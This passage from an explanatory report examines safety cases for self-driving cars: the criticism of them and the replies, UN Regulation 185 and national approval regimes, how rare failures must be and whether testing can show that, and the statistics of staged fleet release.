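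Haddon-Cave's report called the document "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). He thought safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety", in which long reports reassured people who should have been looking for hazards. A British inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints, including that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

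Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) criticizes safety cases more generally. One of its main concerns is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. An engineer whose task is to show that the car yields at crossings will collect recordings in which it did. Even if she is honest and careful, she may never think to check whether it yields to wheelchair users, and a reader of the finished case cannot see what she did not look for. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

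Quantifying confidence in the argument does not solve the problem. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for doing this. Most start with an analyst's confidence in each piece of evidence and combine these opinions using the rules of probability or a related theory. They found examples in which nine methods gave implausible results. They did not show that the other three are reliable, because the published examples of those methods gave them nothing suitable to adapt.

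Calculating confidence can hide missing evidence. Suppose a safety case gives full confidence that 20 of 21 hazards are controlled but has no evidence about the last. A simple average gives 95 percent confidence, even if the last hazard is the one that kills people. The result can also depend on how the hazards are grouped. If each of the 21 hazards is assigned 99 percent confidence, multiplying the figures gives 81 percent. If the same hazards are combined into seven groups and each group is assigned 99 percent, the result is 93 percent, although the system has not changed.

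The evidence for these methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the formula differed from their judgements by about as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated the task, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the formula's parameters. In a survey on another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none of the experts had data on whether it did. Practitioners seem unconvinced. Only one of the 19 interviewed for *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) spoke positively about numerical confidence.

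### Replies to the critics

Even Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wants them to be shorter and written with the people who operate and maintain the system, and he would rename them "risk cases" so that authors start from what could go wrong.

The usual answer to confirmation bias is to have someone else challenge the argument. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety regime after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gives too little attention to this role. He says British and Australian regulators of offshore oil strongly emphasize rigorous challenge to the operator's case. This is compatible with Haddon-Cave's wish to bring the writing in-house, since people who know the aircraft or car can write the case and people with no stake in the answer can then look for flaws in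 it.

At Waymo, the safety case is written by a team independent of the people who developed the safety methods. The specialists responsible for each method then check that the case describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These checks should catch some mistakes, but all of the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the car. Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, says it hires a third party to assess its arguments and evidence. That assessor is more independent than Waymo's reviewers, though Torc is still its client.

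Another reply is to keep a record of doubts, including those that the authors later dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt, with its rationale, underlying assumptions and likely severity. A reviewer can then ask why a doubt was dismissed, and reopen it if the assumptions change. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies doubts from published cases to help authors think of doubts about their own. Its practical value is still unknown because the researchers left user studies for later.

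Some engineers go further and build the whole argument from attempted refutations. In this method, called eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as engineers list reasons it could be false and rule them out. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the result can be written as *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of doubts raised and *x* the number resolved. A score of 9|10 does not mean 90 percent confidence, because the remaining doubt may be more serious than the other nine together. Engineers could also improve the score by adding doubts that are easy to answer, so the list of doubts is more informative than the score.

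Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method combines these ideas. It requires a sound argument first, then a search for defeaters, then an explicit decision about any that remain. Assessors may use probabilities only after they have judged the argument valid and sound. In the example of 21 hazards, the missing evidence would stop the process before anyone calculated an average. This answers much of Graydon and Holloway's criticism, but only if somebody notices that the evidence is missing.

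### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody knows how much safety cases help. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, call the evidence for their value poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work, and reports of successful projects are detailed anecdotes. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues add that safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed technical rules.

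The offshore oil industry shows how hard it is to interpret accident records. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped after safety cases became compulsory. But much else changed after the Piper Alpha disaster, and major accidents were already rare. If they had been happening once a decade on average, there would be a 14 percent chance of 20 years without one even if nothing had improved. Leveson had claimed the opposite, that offshore oil and some other industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim.

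There is somewhat better evidence that preparing a case helps companies find hazards. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some operators had never examined their work so systematically before. The review found mixed opinions about the effect on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

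Robotaxi companies could produce better evidence about safety cases than oil platform operators can, because robotaxi crashes are far more common than platform explosions. Waymo already predicts a collision rate before each release. If companies published such predictions in advance, outsiders could compare them with the crashes that followed and see whether the safety cases had been right.

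## What regulators require manufacturers to show

Waymo and Aurora choose how much of their safety cases to publish. Under new United Nations rules, manufacturers in many countries will have to submit a safety case to an authority before they can sell a self-driving car. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted these rules on 24 June 2026. The rules specify in detail how a manufacturer must organise its work and support its claims, but only in general terms how safely the car must drive.

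### One set of requirements under two treaties

The forum adopted two parallel texts because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include Japan, Britain and the EU countries. Most members use type approval, in which an authority examines a design before the manufacturer may sell it. If one country approves a design under the Regulation, the other countries that apply the Regulation recognise the approval. The Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

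Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should begin the process of bringing some or all of the text into its own law, and must notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot. Countries may also keep stricter rules. Before the June vote, the law firm Sidley predicted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the text into American regulations.

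Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. No authority can approve a car under the Regulation until it is in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer.

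### From the company's procedures to its incident reports

A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may accept a risk and responding to incidents. Auditors must examine the system, which has to cover the vehicle's whole life. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that the obligations also affect suppliers and software developers. An audit could establish that staff investigate every late detection of a pedestrian, but not how often late detections happen.

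The manufacturer must also submit a safety case arguing that the automated driving system presents no unreasonable risk. The January 2026 draft required the manufacturer to describe the system's operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the car will meet. To judge a failure rate, the authority would also need to know how often each condition occurs.

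The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible. The European Union has had a detailed version of this rule for simulators since 2022. It requires an assessment of five properties:

- what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it;
- how accurately it reproduces real data;
- whether its data and algorithms are sound;
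- what training and experience its users need;
- whether it suits the ODD and the claim it supports.

For a claim about yielding at crossings, the manufacturer might film pedestrians stepping off a kerb on a test track, recreate the scenes in the simulator and compare when the software detects each person. The EU rule does not specify how closely the track and simulator results must match. In Zhao and colleagues' invented example, the simulator failed a 95 percent requirement but would have satisfied an assessor who required only 80 percent.

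The authority can then run its own confirmatory tests. Under guidance the European Commission proposed in April 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would choose scenarios based on the ODD and the scenarios in the manufacturer's safety case. They could also consider the safety claims and the description of the system, and could run the tests in a simulator. These tests help check whether the manufacturer has described its car honestly, but they provide little information about rare failures. If a car passes 100 randomly chosen scenarios, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3 percent per scenario. That bound does not apply to ordinary driving when assessors pick the scenarios deliberately.

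After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Each vehicle must carry a recorder that stores data about these events. A May draft of the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, contains reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which events count as critical. These thresholds determine what a manufacturer must report and do not set a maximum crash rate for its cars.

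Counting warning signs as well as crashes could reveal problems sooner. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a study that the European Commission presented in October, based on American recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The study tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. Following distance scored 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash would rank as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5. Crashes are so rare that most alarms based on such a measurement would still come from normal driving. The scores might also differ for automated cars.

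Bennett Jones notes that the framework assumes a car's software will not keep learning on the road in ways that change how the car drives. If it did, each car might gradually become a different system from the one the authority approved. Engineers can still retrain the software centrally and send out a new version.

### The wording of the threshold

The UN rules require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The January draft, as quoted by Sidley, also contained more specific duties. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in that draft. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group presented the texts to the forum in March and said they rely more on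 the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

An earlier UN rule shows what a numerical pass mark looks like. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how UN Regulation No. 157, for level 3 systems on motorways, uses models to separate the crashes that an ADS must avoid from those it may not be able to avoid. One case is a slower car cutting in. If that car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, as the other car enters the lane, is more than

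*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared. Braking away a speed difference of *v* uses up *v*²/12 metres of the gap, which the car would otherwise close in *v*/12 seconds. The second term allows for a short delay before full braking. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A tester can set up a gap of 12 metres on a track and see whether the cars touch.

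A formula like this applies to only one manoeuvre on one kind of road. Regulation 185 also has to cover city streets, and nobody has a comparable formula for situations such as a child hidden behind a parked van. The regulation therefore needs a more general comparison, and manufacturers have considerable freedom in how they make it.

In July 2026, experts working on the guidance proposed that a manufacturer should explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver is and how it applies that concept, with no single approach "presumed better". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer could compare the automated driving system (ADS) with a reference driver, or define the behaviour expected of a careful driver. If it uses crash data from a population of drivers, it has to select and interpret the data appropriately.

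The choice of human benchmark can determine the result, because a reference driver with slower responses is easier to match. Waymo's and IIHS's injury benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of about five.

### How the main markets differ

The table shows the position at the end of 2026. Britain's full scheme is not yet in force.

| | What the company must show | To whom | When | Who checks |
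|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An audited management system and a safety case for no unreasonable risk | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reports afterwards | The authority, through audits and its own tests |
| European Union | Test results and documents showing no unreasonable risk | An approval authority in a member state | Before sale, with reports afterwards | The authority and its technical experts |
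| Britain | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The Transport Secretary | Before authorisation, and throughout use | Government agencies and incident inspectors |
| United States, federal | Compliance with general vehicle standards; crash reports | NHTSA | No approval before sale; reports after crashes | The company first, then NHTSA if it investigates |
| California | Test results and a declaration that the vehicles are safe | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and another agency for paid rides | Before each stage of testing and use | The agencies, largely from company documents |
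| China | Compliance with national requirements and tests | The industry ministry, and local authorities for road use | Before sale or local operation | The ministry, its test bodies and local authorities |

**European Union.** The EU has had a regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The European Commission explains in the preamble that these systems are so complex that performance tests need to be supported by documents showing the absence of unreasonable risk during the system's lifetime. The Commission has also published guidance on the tests that authorities should carry out themselves. EU law can incorporate a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025).

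The 2022 regulation also gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these also lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026. A manufacturer that adopts this criterion before release therefore has to argue that its system will meet it, because it cannot demonstrate this by driving.

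**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Transport Secretary authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must issue a statement of safety principles for judging what is safe. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second. For example, cheap robotaxis might crash less often per mile than human drivers but draw so many passengers from trains that total crashes rise.

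Each authorised vehicle has one company that is legally responsible for how it drives. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Ministers planned to issue permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

**United States.** An American manufacturer certifies for itself that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. These cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests how well an ADS drives. NHTSA relies on its powers after release to collect crash reports, investigate possible defects and order recalls. American law also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk", but mainly as a reason for the government to act against a vehicle already on the road, whereas a European manufacturer must argue before sale that no such risk exists.

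The UN approach would be hard to copy into the federal standards, which must by law be objective, because two competent engineers could disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long comment period on possible chapters, including one on safety cases. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and is intended to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked for a three-year extension of its authority to collect crash reports, with changes to reduce paperwork.

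California fills part of the gap by requiring separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to deploy cars to the public. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The motor vehicle department's long-standing rules, which it began to revise in 2025, require an applicant for deployment to describe its testing and certify that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe. The department can refuse a permit or suspend one, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

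**China.** The industry ministry approves vehicle models before sale, and local authorities decide where automated cars may operate. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two level 3 cars for limited use, one in Beijing and one in Chongqing. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Chinese manufacturers may therefore face more specific tests than the UN text requires.

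### What an approval certifies

An approval under Regulation 185 will certify that an authority examined the company's procedures and its argument, ran some tests and judged the result adequate, but not that anyone has demonstrated a failure rate. A safety case may include such a rate, perhaps a bound on how often the car fails to yield at crossings, and an authority may find it persuasive. But the safety cases for two approved cars could use different measures, at different levels of confidence.

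There are good reasons for this choice. If regulators required a demonstrated death rate before release, few companies could drive the necessary hundreds of millions of miles without selling rides. A single limit would also have to suit both a shuttle that never exceeds 15 miles an hour and a lorry on a motorway. Developers of learned systems can train a network on the scenarios in a published test, so a pass is weaker evidence of how the system will handle situations that the test leaves out. A safety case makes the manufacturer look for hazards that the regulator doesn't know about. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) told NHTSA that it supports the draft's emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules.

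The main drawback is that the threshold depends on which authority assesses the car. Suppose one authority considers a risk unreasonable if it is higher than the average driver's, and an authority in another country does so if it is higher than half the average driver's. A car that crashes 70 percent as often as the average driver would pass with the first and fail with the second. The manufacturer could apply to the first, and the second authority's country would then have to recognise the approval if that country applies Regulation 185. In response to a question from Switzerland, Britain's representative said that the competencies required of approval authorities apply only to the authority granting an approval, not to those receiving it from abroad. However, each country's traffic law still determines whether the car may drive itself on that country's roads.

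Regulators are trying to make these judgements more uniform. The UN working group set up a workshop, first held on 15 October 2026, for authorities and manufacturers to compare their interpretations. The official guidance should also help, but it adds no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, about two months after the Regulation might enter into force.

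A British paper from September 2026 points out that Regulation 185 has some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An authority may therefore have to enforce a requirement without specific instructions for checking whether it has been met.

Some companies now use one AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan's paper warns that such a model makes it difficult to see how the car reached a decision, reproduce a failure or find its cause. Using a single model also weakens a common form of safety case. The argument about yielding at a crossing treated detecting the pedestrian and deciding to stop as separate steps, each with its own test. If one network does both, there may be no separate detection step to test, and the company would need evidence about the whole manoeuvre instead.

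The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through another management system, covering training data, model development and updates, rather than through tests specific to each product. This would be easier for authorities to administer but would move the rules even further from measuring how the car drives.

An authority could make the threshold clearer by requiring each manufacturer to state the failure rate it claims and its confidence in that claim. This would not impose one number on everyone. The UN group responsible for revising the rules has until January 2029 to propose amendments, and by then authorities could have been approving cars for almost two years.

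## How rare failures must be, and whether that must be shown before release

The third premise of the claim that testing can certify self-driving cars is that testing can show their failure rate is low enough. The new UN rules do not settle how low that rate must be or whether testing can show it. For some other products, it is clear whether testing can. A medical trial lasting a few months can show that a diagnostic program misses few enough patients, but no feasible test can show that an airliner's controls fail rarely enough.

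### An eye test, a car and an airliner

In 2017, ten American primary care clinics tested IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's review. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that 900 people enrolled and 819 had results that could be fully analysed. Expert readers found the disease in 198 of the 819. The software caught 173 of those cases, a sensitivity of about 87 percent (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 91).

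The software missed one case in eight and still passed, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent. Its planners hoped for 85 percent. Let *p*₀ be the miss rate to rule out, 0.25, and *p*₁ the miss rate they hoped for, 0.15. To give a bad system at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing and a good one an 85 percent chance, the trial needed

*n* = [1.96 · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.04 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)² ≈ 149

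patients with the disease. For rare failures and the same 40 percent margin between *p*₀ and *p*₁, the formula simplifies to about 48/*p*₀. The table applies it to fatal car crashes, using the IIHS rate for human drivers off the freeway, and to aircraft.

| | Highest failure rate allowed | Shortest test, with no failures (95% confidence) | Test that a product 40% better than the limit would probably pass | What happens in practice |
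|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-disease software | 25% of cases missed | 11 patients with the disease | 149 patients with the disease | A trial before approval |
| Car | 2.21 fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 136 million miles | 2.2 billion miles | Release on other evidence, then counting |
| Aircraft | One catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 48 billion hours | Analysis of parts and checks on how engineers developed the software |

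A 25 percent miss rate is often better than the alternative. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and in earlier studies eye specialists found between 33 and 73 percent of cases. Trials of this size are also easy to repeat. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that researchers ran at eight clinics in nine months when the maker paired the software with a cheaper handheld camera.

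The 2017 trial established only the software's average accuracy. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 86 percent. Only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian, too few to say much about that group. An almost identical version had scored 97 percent on a laboratory collection of images, ten points higher than in the clinics.

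### How aviation approves what it cannot measure

According to Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification*, the one-in-a-billion per-hour target for aircraft comes from the aim that no catastrophic failure should occur in the service life of an aircraft type. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. A failure that occurs at the target rate has about a 6 percent chance of happening in that time.

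For hardware, engineers can use the failure rates of a design's parts to calculate whether it meets the target. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also requires designers, in its guidance on aircraft systems (*AC 25.1309-1B*), to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to calculate how often design mistakes in software cause failures, so the aviation industry controls how engineers develop the software. Engineers first rate each function on a five-step scale by the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178C, the main software standard, then requires more checks for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. Developers derive detailed requirements from the requirements for the whole aircraft, and trace the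 code back to the detailed requirements.

For the most critical software, tests must also show that every condition in a decision affects the result. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false. These checks find mistakes but do not measure the failure rate. Confidence that the remaining mistakes are rare enough comes largely from the good service record of software developed this way.

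Such checks reveal much less about a neural network. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that developers cannot trace learned weights back to higher-level requirements, and may be unable to identify how a network could fail. The code that runs a network mostly repeats a few arithmetic operations, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all of it without showing whether the network recognises a runway. The FAA considers its existing software guidance inadequate for learned components, and wants companies to use them first in functions whose failure would do little harm.

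European rules for AI in aviation are also unfinished. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover software that assists people or works alongside them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Industry engineers are writing their own standard for learned components, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026.

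So carmakers cannot simply apply aviation's solution to the learned parts of their cars, because no process for developing learned software has a comparable service record in safety-critical use.

### What "safe enough" could mean for a car

Waymo's safety case and the UN rules both use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman (2025) argues in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* that in the car industry the phrase means only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to recall. He compares it to calling food "non-toxic", which does not mean the food is edible. The phrase can serve as a test only if there is a standard to compare the risk against, and four candidate standards lead to very different requirements.

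| Criterion | Fatal crashes allowed per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 2.21 | 136 million |
| Safer than an attentive driver, if inattentive or reckless driving causes half of fatal crashes | 1.1 | 271 million |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | No fixed number | No fixed number |
| Pedestrians no worse off, if they die in a fifth of fatal crashes | 0.44 | 680 million |
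| A smaller group no worse off, if its members die in 1% of fatal crashes | 0.022 | 14 billion |

The average driver is the easiest standard to apply because crash records cover everyone on the road. The rate for an attentive driver depends on an assumption, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Removing only the 30 percent of fatal crashes that involve alcohol would give a limit of 1.55 and a test of 194 million miles. Investigators can also apply the attentive-driver standard to individual crashes by asking whether a sober, attentive person would have avoided them. This method needs no mileage estimate, but it can be used only after a crash.

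Under the British legal principle of reducing risk to **as low as reasonably practicable**, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 10,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year for five years, and together cause five deaths a year. An extra sensor on each car would prevent one of those deaths each year, or five over the cars' lives. If regulators value preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $50 million, or $5,000 per car. If the company had to spend up to three times the benefit, or $15,000 per car, it would have to fit a sensor costing $12,000 but not one costing $20,000.

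A car that is already safer than human drivers can still violate this principle if its maker left out a cheap improvement. The acceptable failure rate also falls as technology gets cheaper. But the calculation requires an estimate of how many deaths the sensor would prevent, and deaths are too rare for a company to measure that directly before release.

**No group made worse off** is a separate requirement because total deaths can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths in a city, 80 among people in vehicles and 20 among pedestrians. If automated cars cut deaths in vehicles to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30, total deaths fall by 30 percent while pedestrian deaths rise by 50 percent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list avoiding this kind of risk transfer among the conditions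 that "safer than a human driver" leaves out. They also want to rule out negligent driving by the computer, so that a good average would not excuse a car that ran a red light.

Waymo's record so far does not suggest such a transfer, since its cars have significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than the human benchmark. But the table shows that nobody can strictly test this criterion for deaths in small groups. A developer would have to rely on injury data, simulations and tests of how well the car detects people in each group.

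### The cost of waiting

If even the easiest criterion takes more than 100 million miles to demonstrate, a regulator could insist on waiting for better evidence or better cars. Nidhi Kalra, who had calculated the required mileage with Paddock, then worked with David Groves to estimate the consequences of waiting. Their model, presented in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), combines assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people travel and how safe ordinary cars become.

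In one scenario, Americans could buy automated cars in 2020 that were 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars became about 90 percent safer by 2035 and accounted for 80 percent of travel after 40 years. By 2070 they had saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators waited until 2040 for cars that were nearly perfect. These cars reached 80 percent of travel sooner, in 30 years, but saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. By this estimate, waiting would lead to 520,000 more deaths.

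Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. They ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

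In a rough version of the model, human drivers would otherwise cause 40,000 deaths a year, and adoption and safety both increase linearly between the values in the two scenarios. Early release then saves about 840,000 lives over 50 years, compared with 430,000 for late release. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND's scenario includes growth in travel. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years. The rest are saved later, when cars that are 90 percent safer do much of the driving.

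The result therefore depends on the cars improving after release. If they stayed only 10 percent safer than human drivers, early release would save about 96,000 lives in 50 years instead of 840,000. Another assumption in the model is that someone can tell when a car has become 10 percent safer. Showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths with 80 percent power takes about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for judging whether a car had reached such a threshold. A regulator who adopted the early-release policy would have to act on an estimate that could be too high or too low.

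The same arithmetic can justify releasing cars that are initially more dangerous than human drivers. Suppose the cars start out 10 percent worse than human drivers and still become 90 percent safer after 15 years. In the rough model, they cause about 30 additional deaths in the first 18 months but save about 830,000 lives by the end. Anyone who objects to releasing them is relying on something other than the total number of deaths.

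### Who takes the risk

Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects that people face real risk early on for the sake of later safety that is only an aspiration. A company may run out of money, or its cars may stop improving, after people have died. He adds that companies impose the risks of testing on vulnerable people and are not required to have independent technical oversight.

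Medical testing has different safeguards. Everyone in the eye-disease trial gave written consent, an ethics board approved the study at each clinic, and an outside firm locked the software and held the results so that the maker could not alter them. Nobody asks pedestrians for consent before a robotaxi drives down their street, and they cannot easily opt out.

Pedestrians do not consent to human drivers, including newly licensed teenagers, any more than they consent to automated cars. Keeping automated cars off the road leaves pedestrians exposed to the drivers those cars would have replaced. Lack of consent is therefore a weak argument against a car that is at least as safe for pedestrians as the driver it replaces, but a much stronger one against a car that is more dangerous for them now but may save other people in 2050. Before release, a company often cannot show which kind of car it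 has.

Koopman's other main objection concerns trust. He criticises companies for relentlessly blaming human drivers and withholding information about incidents. He wants them to state their release criteria in advance, track the results and accept a fair share of responsibility when their cars contribute to a crash. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* also criticises the industry for claiming success on safety before it can be statistically confident about deaths.

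Kalra shares part of this concern. She warned in 2017 that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, even if the car was relatively safe, and that this could lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the rough model, a backlash that delayed both adoption and improvement by five years would lead to about 144,000 additional deaths by 2070. So even someone who cares only about total deaths has reason to avoid a careless release.

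### Releasing in stages

Expanding a fleet in stages, as Bishop and colleagues recommend, avoids some of this conflict because it can limit the harm a bad system does before someone notices.

Suppose a new fleet injures and kills people at twice the human rate without anyone knowing. At the 2024 national rates, human drivers injure 0.74 people per million miles and kill 0.012. Over 17.6 million miles, they would injure about 13 people. If the company agrees to stop when its cars have injured 20 people over that distance, a fleet as safe as human drivers has about a 4 percent chance of being stopped by mistake. The more dangerous fleet would injure 26 people on average and has a 90 percent chance of reaching 20. The table shows how the harm grows with mileage, and how likely the company would be to detect the problem with a similar test if it checked only once, at the mileage shown.

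| Miles driven at twice the human rate | Expected injuries | Expected deaths | Chance that the injury count exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 | 0.02 | 19% |
| 5 million | 7 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 10 million | 15 | 0.2 | 72% |
| 17.6 million | 26 | 0.4 | 90% |

About half of the 26 injuries would have happened with human drivers too, so the expected harm from the experiment is 13 extra injuries and a one-in-five chance of an extra death. A sequential test, which is designed for checking data repeatedly as they accumulate, would on average stop the bad fleet after about half as many injuries. The calculation treats every injury as a separate event. Crashes that injure several people at once would make the count more erratic and the problem harder to detect.

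Keeping the fleet small matters most when information arrives late. If 1,000 cars drive day and night at 25 miles an hour, they cover 17.6 million miles in a month. If the company then takes two more months to confirm the injuries from police reports, the cars would injure another 54 people and probably kill one in that time. With 100 cars, covering that distance would take almost ten months, but the same delay would add only five injuries.

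A staged release can keep most of the benefit that Kalra and Groves estimated. In the rough model, automated cars average about 1 percent of American travel in their first year, or 33 billion miles. A fleet of that size would drive 17.6 million miles in about five hours. Even a year spent on a small first stage would sacrifice little of the benefit if manufacturers needed that time to build factories anyway. If it did delay the whole programme by a year, about 29,000 more people would die by 2070 under the rough model, most of them decades later.

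If the company drives its first 17.6 million miles in one district, the people there bear all the early risk, while the benefits of a successful system spread across the country. The company could divide the miles among several districts, but it would then take longer to notice a fault that appears only on one district's streets. It could also agree on the stopping rule with the city beforehand and let an outside body count the injuries, much as the eye-disease trial relied on an independent firm.

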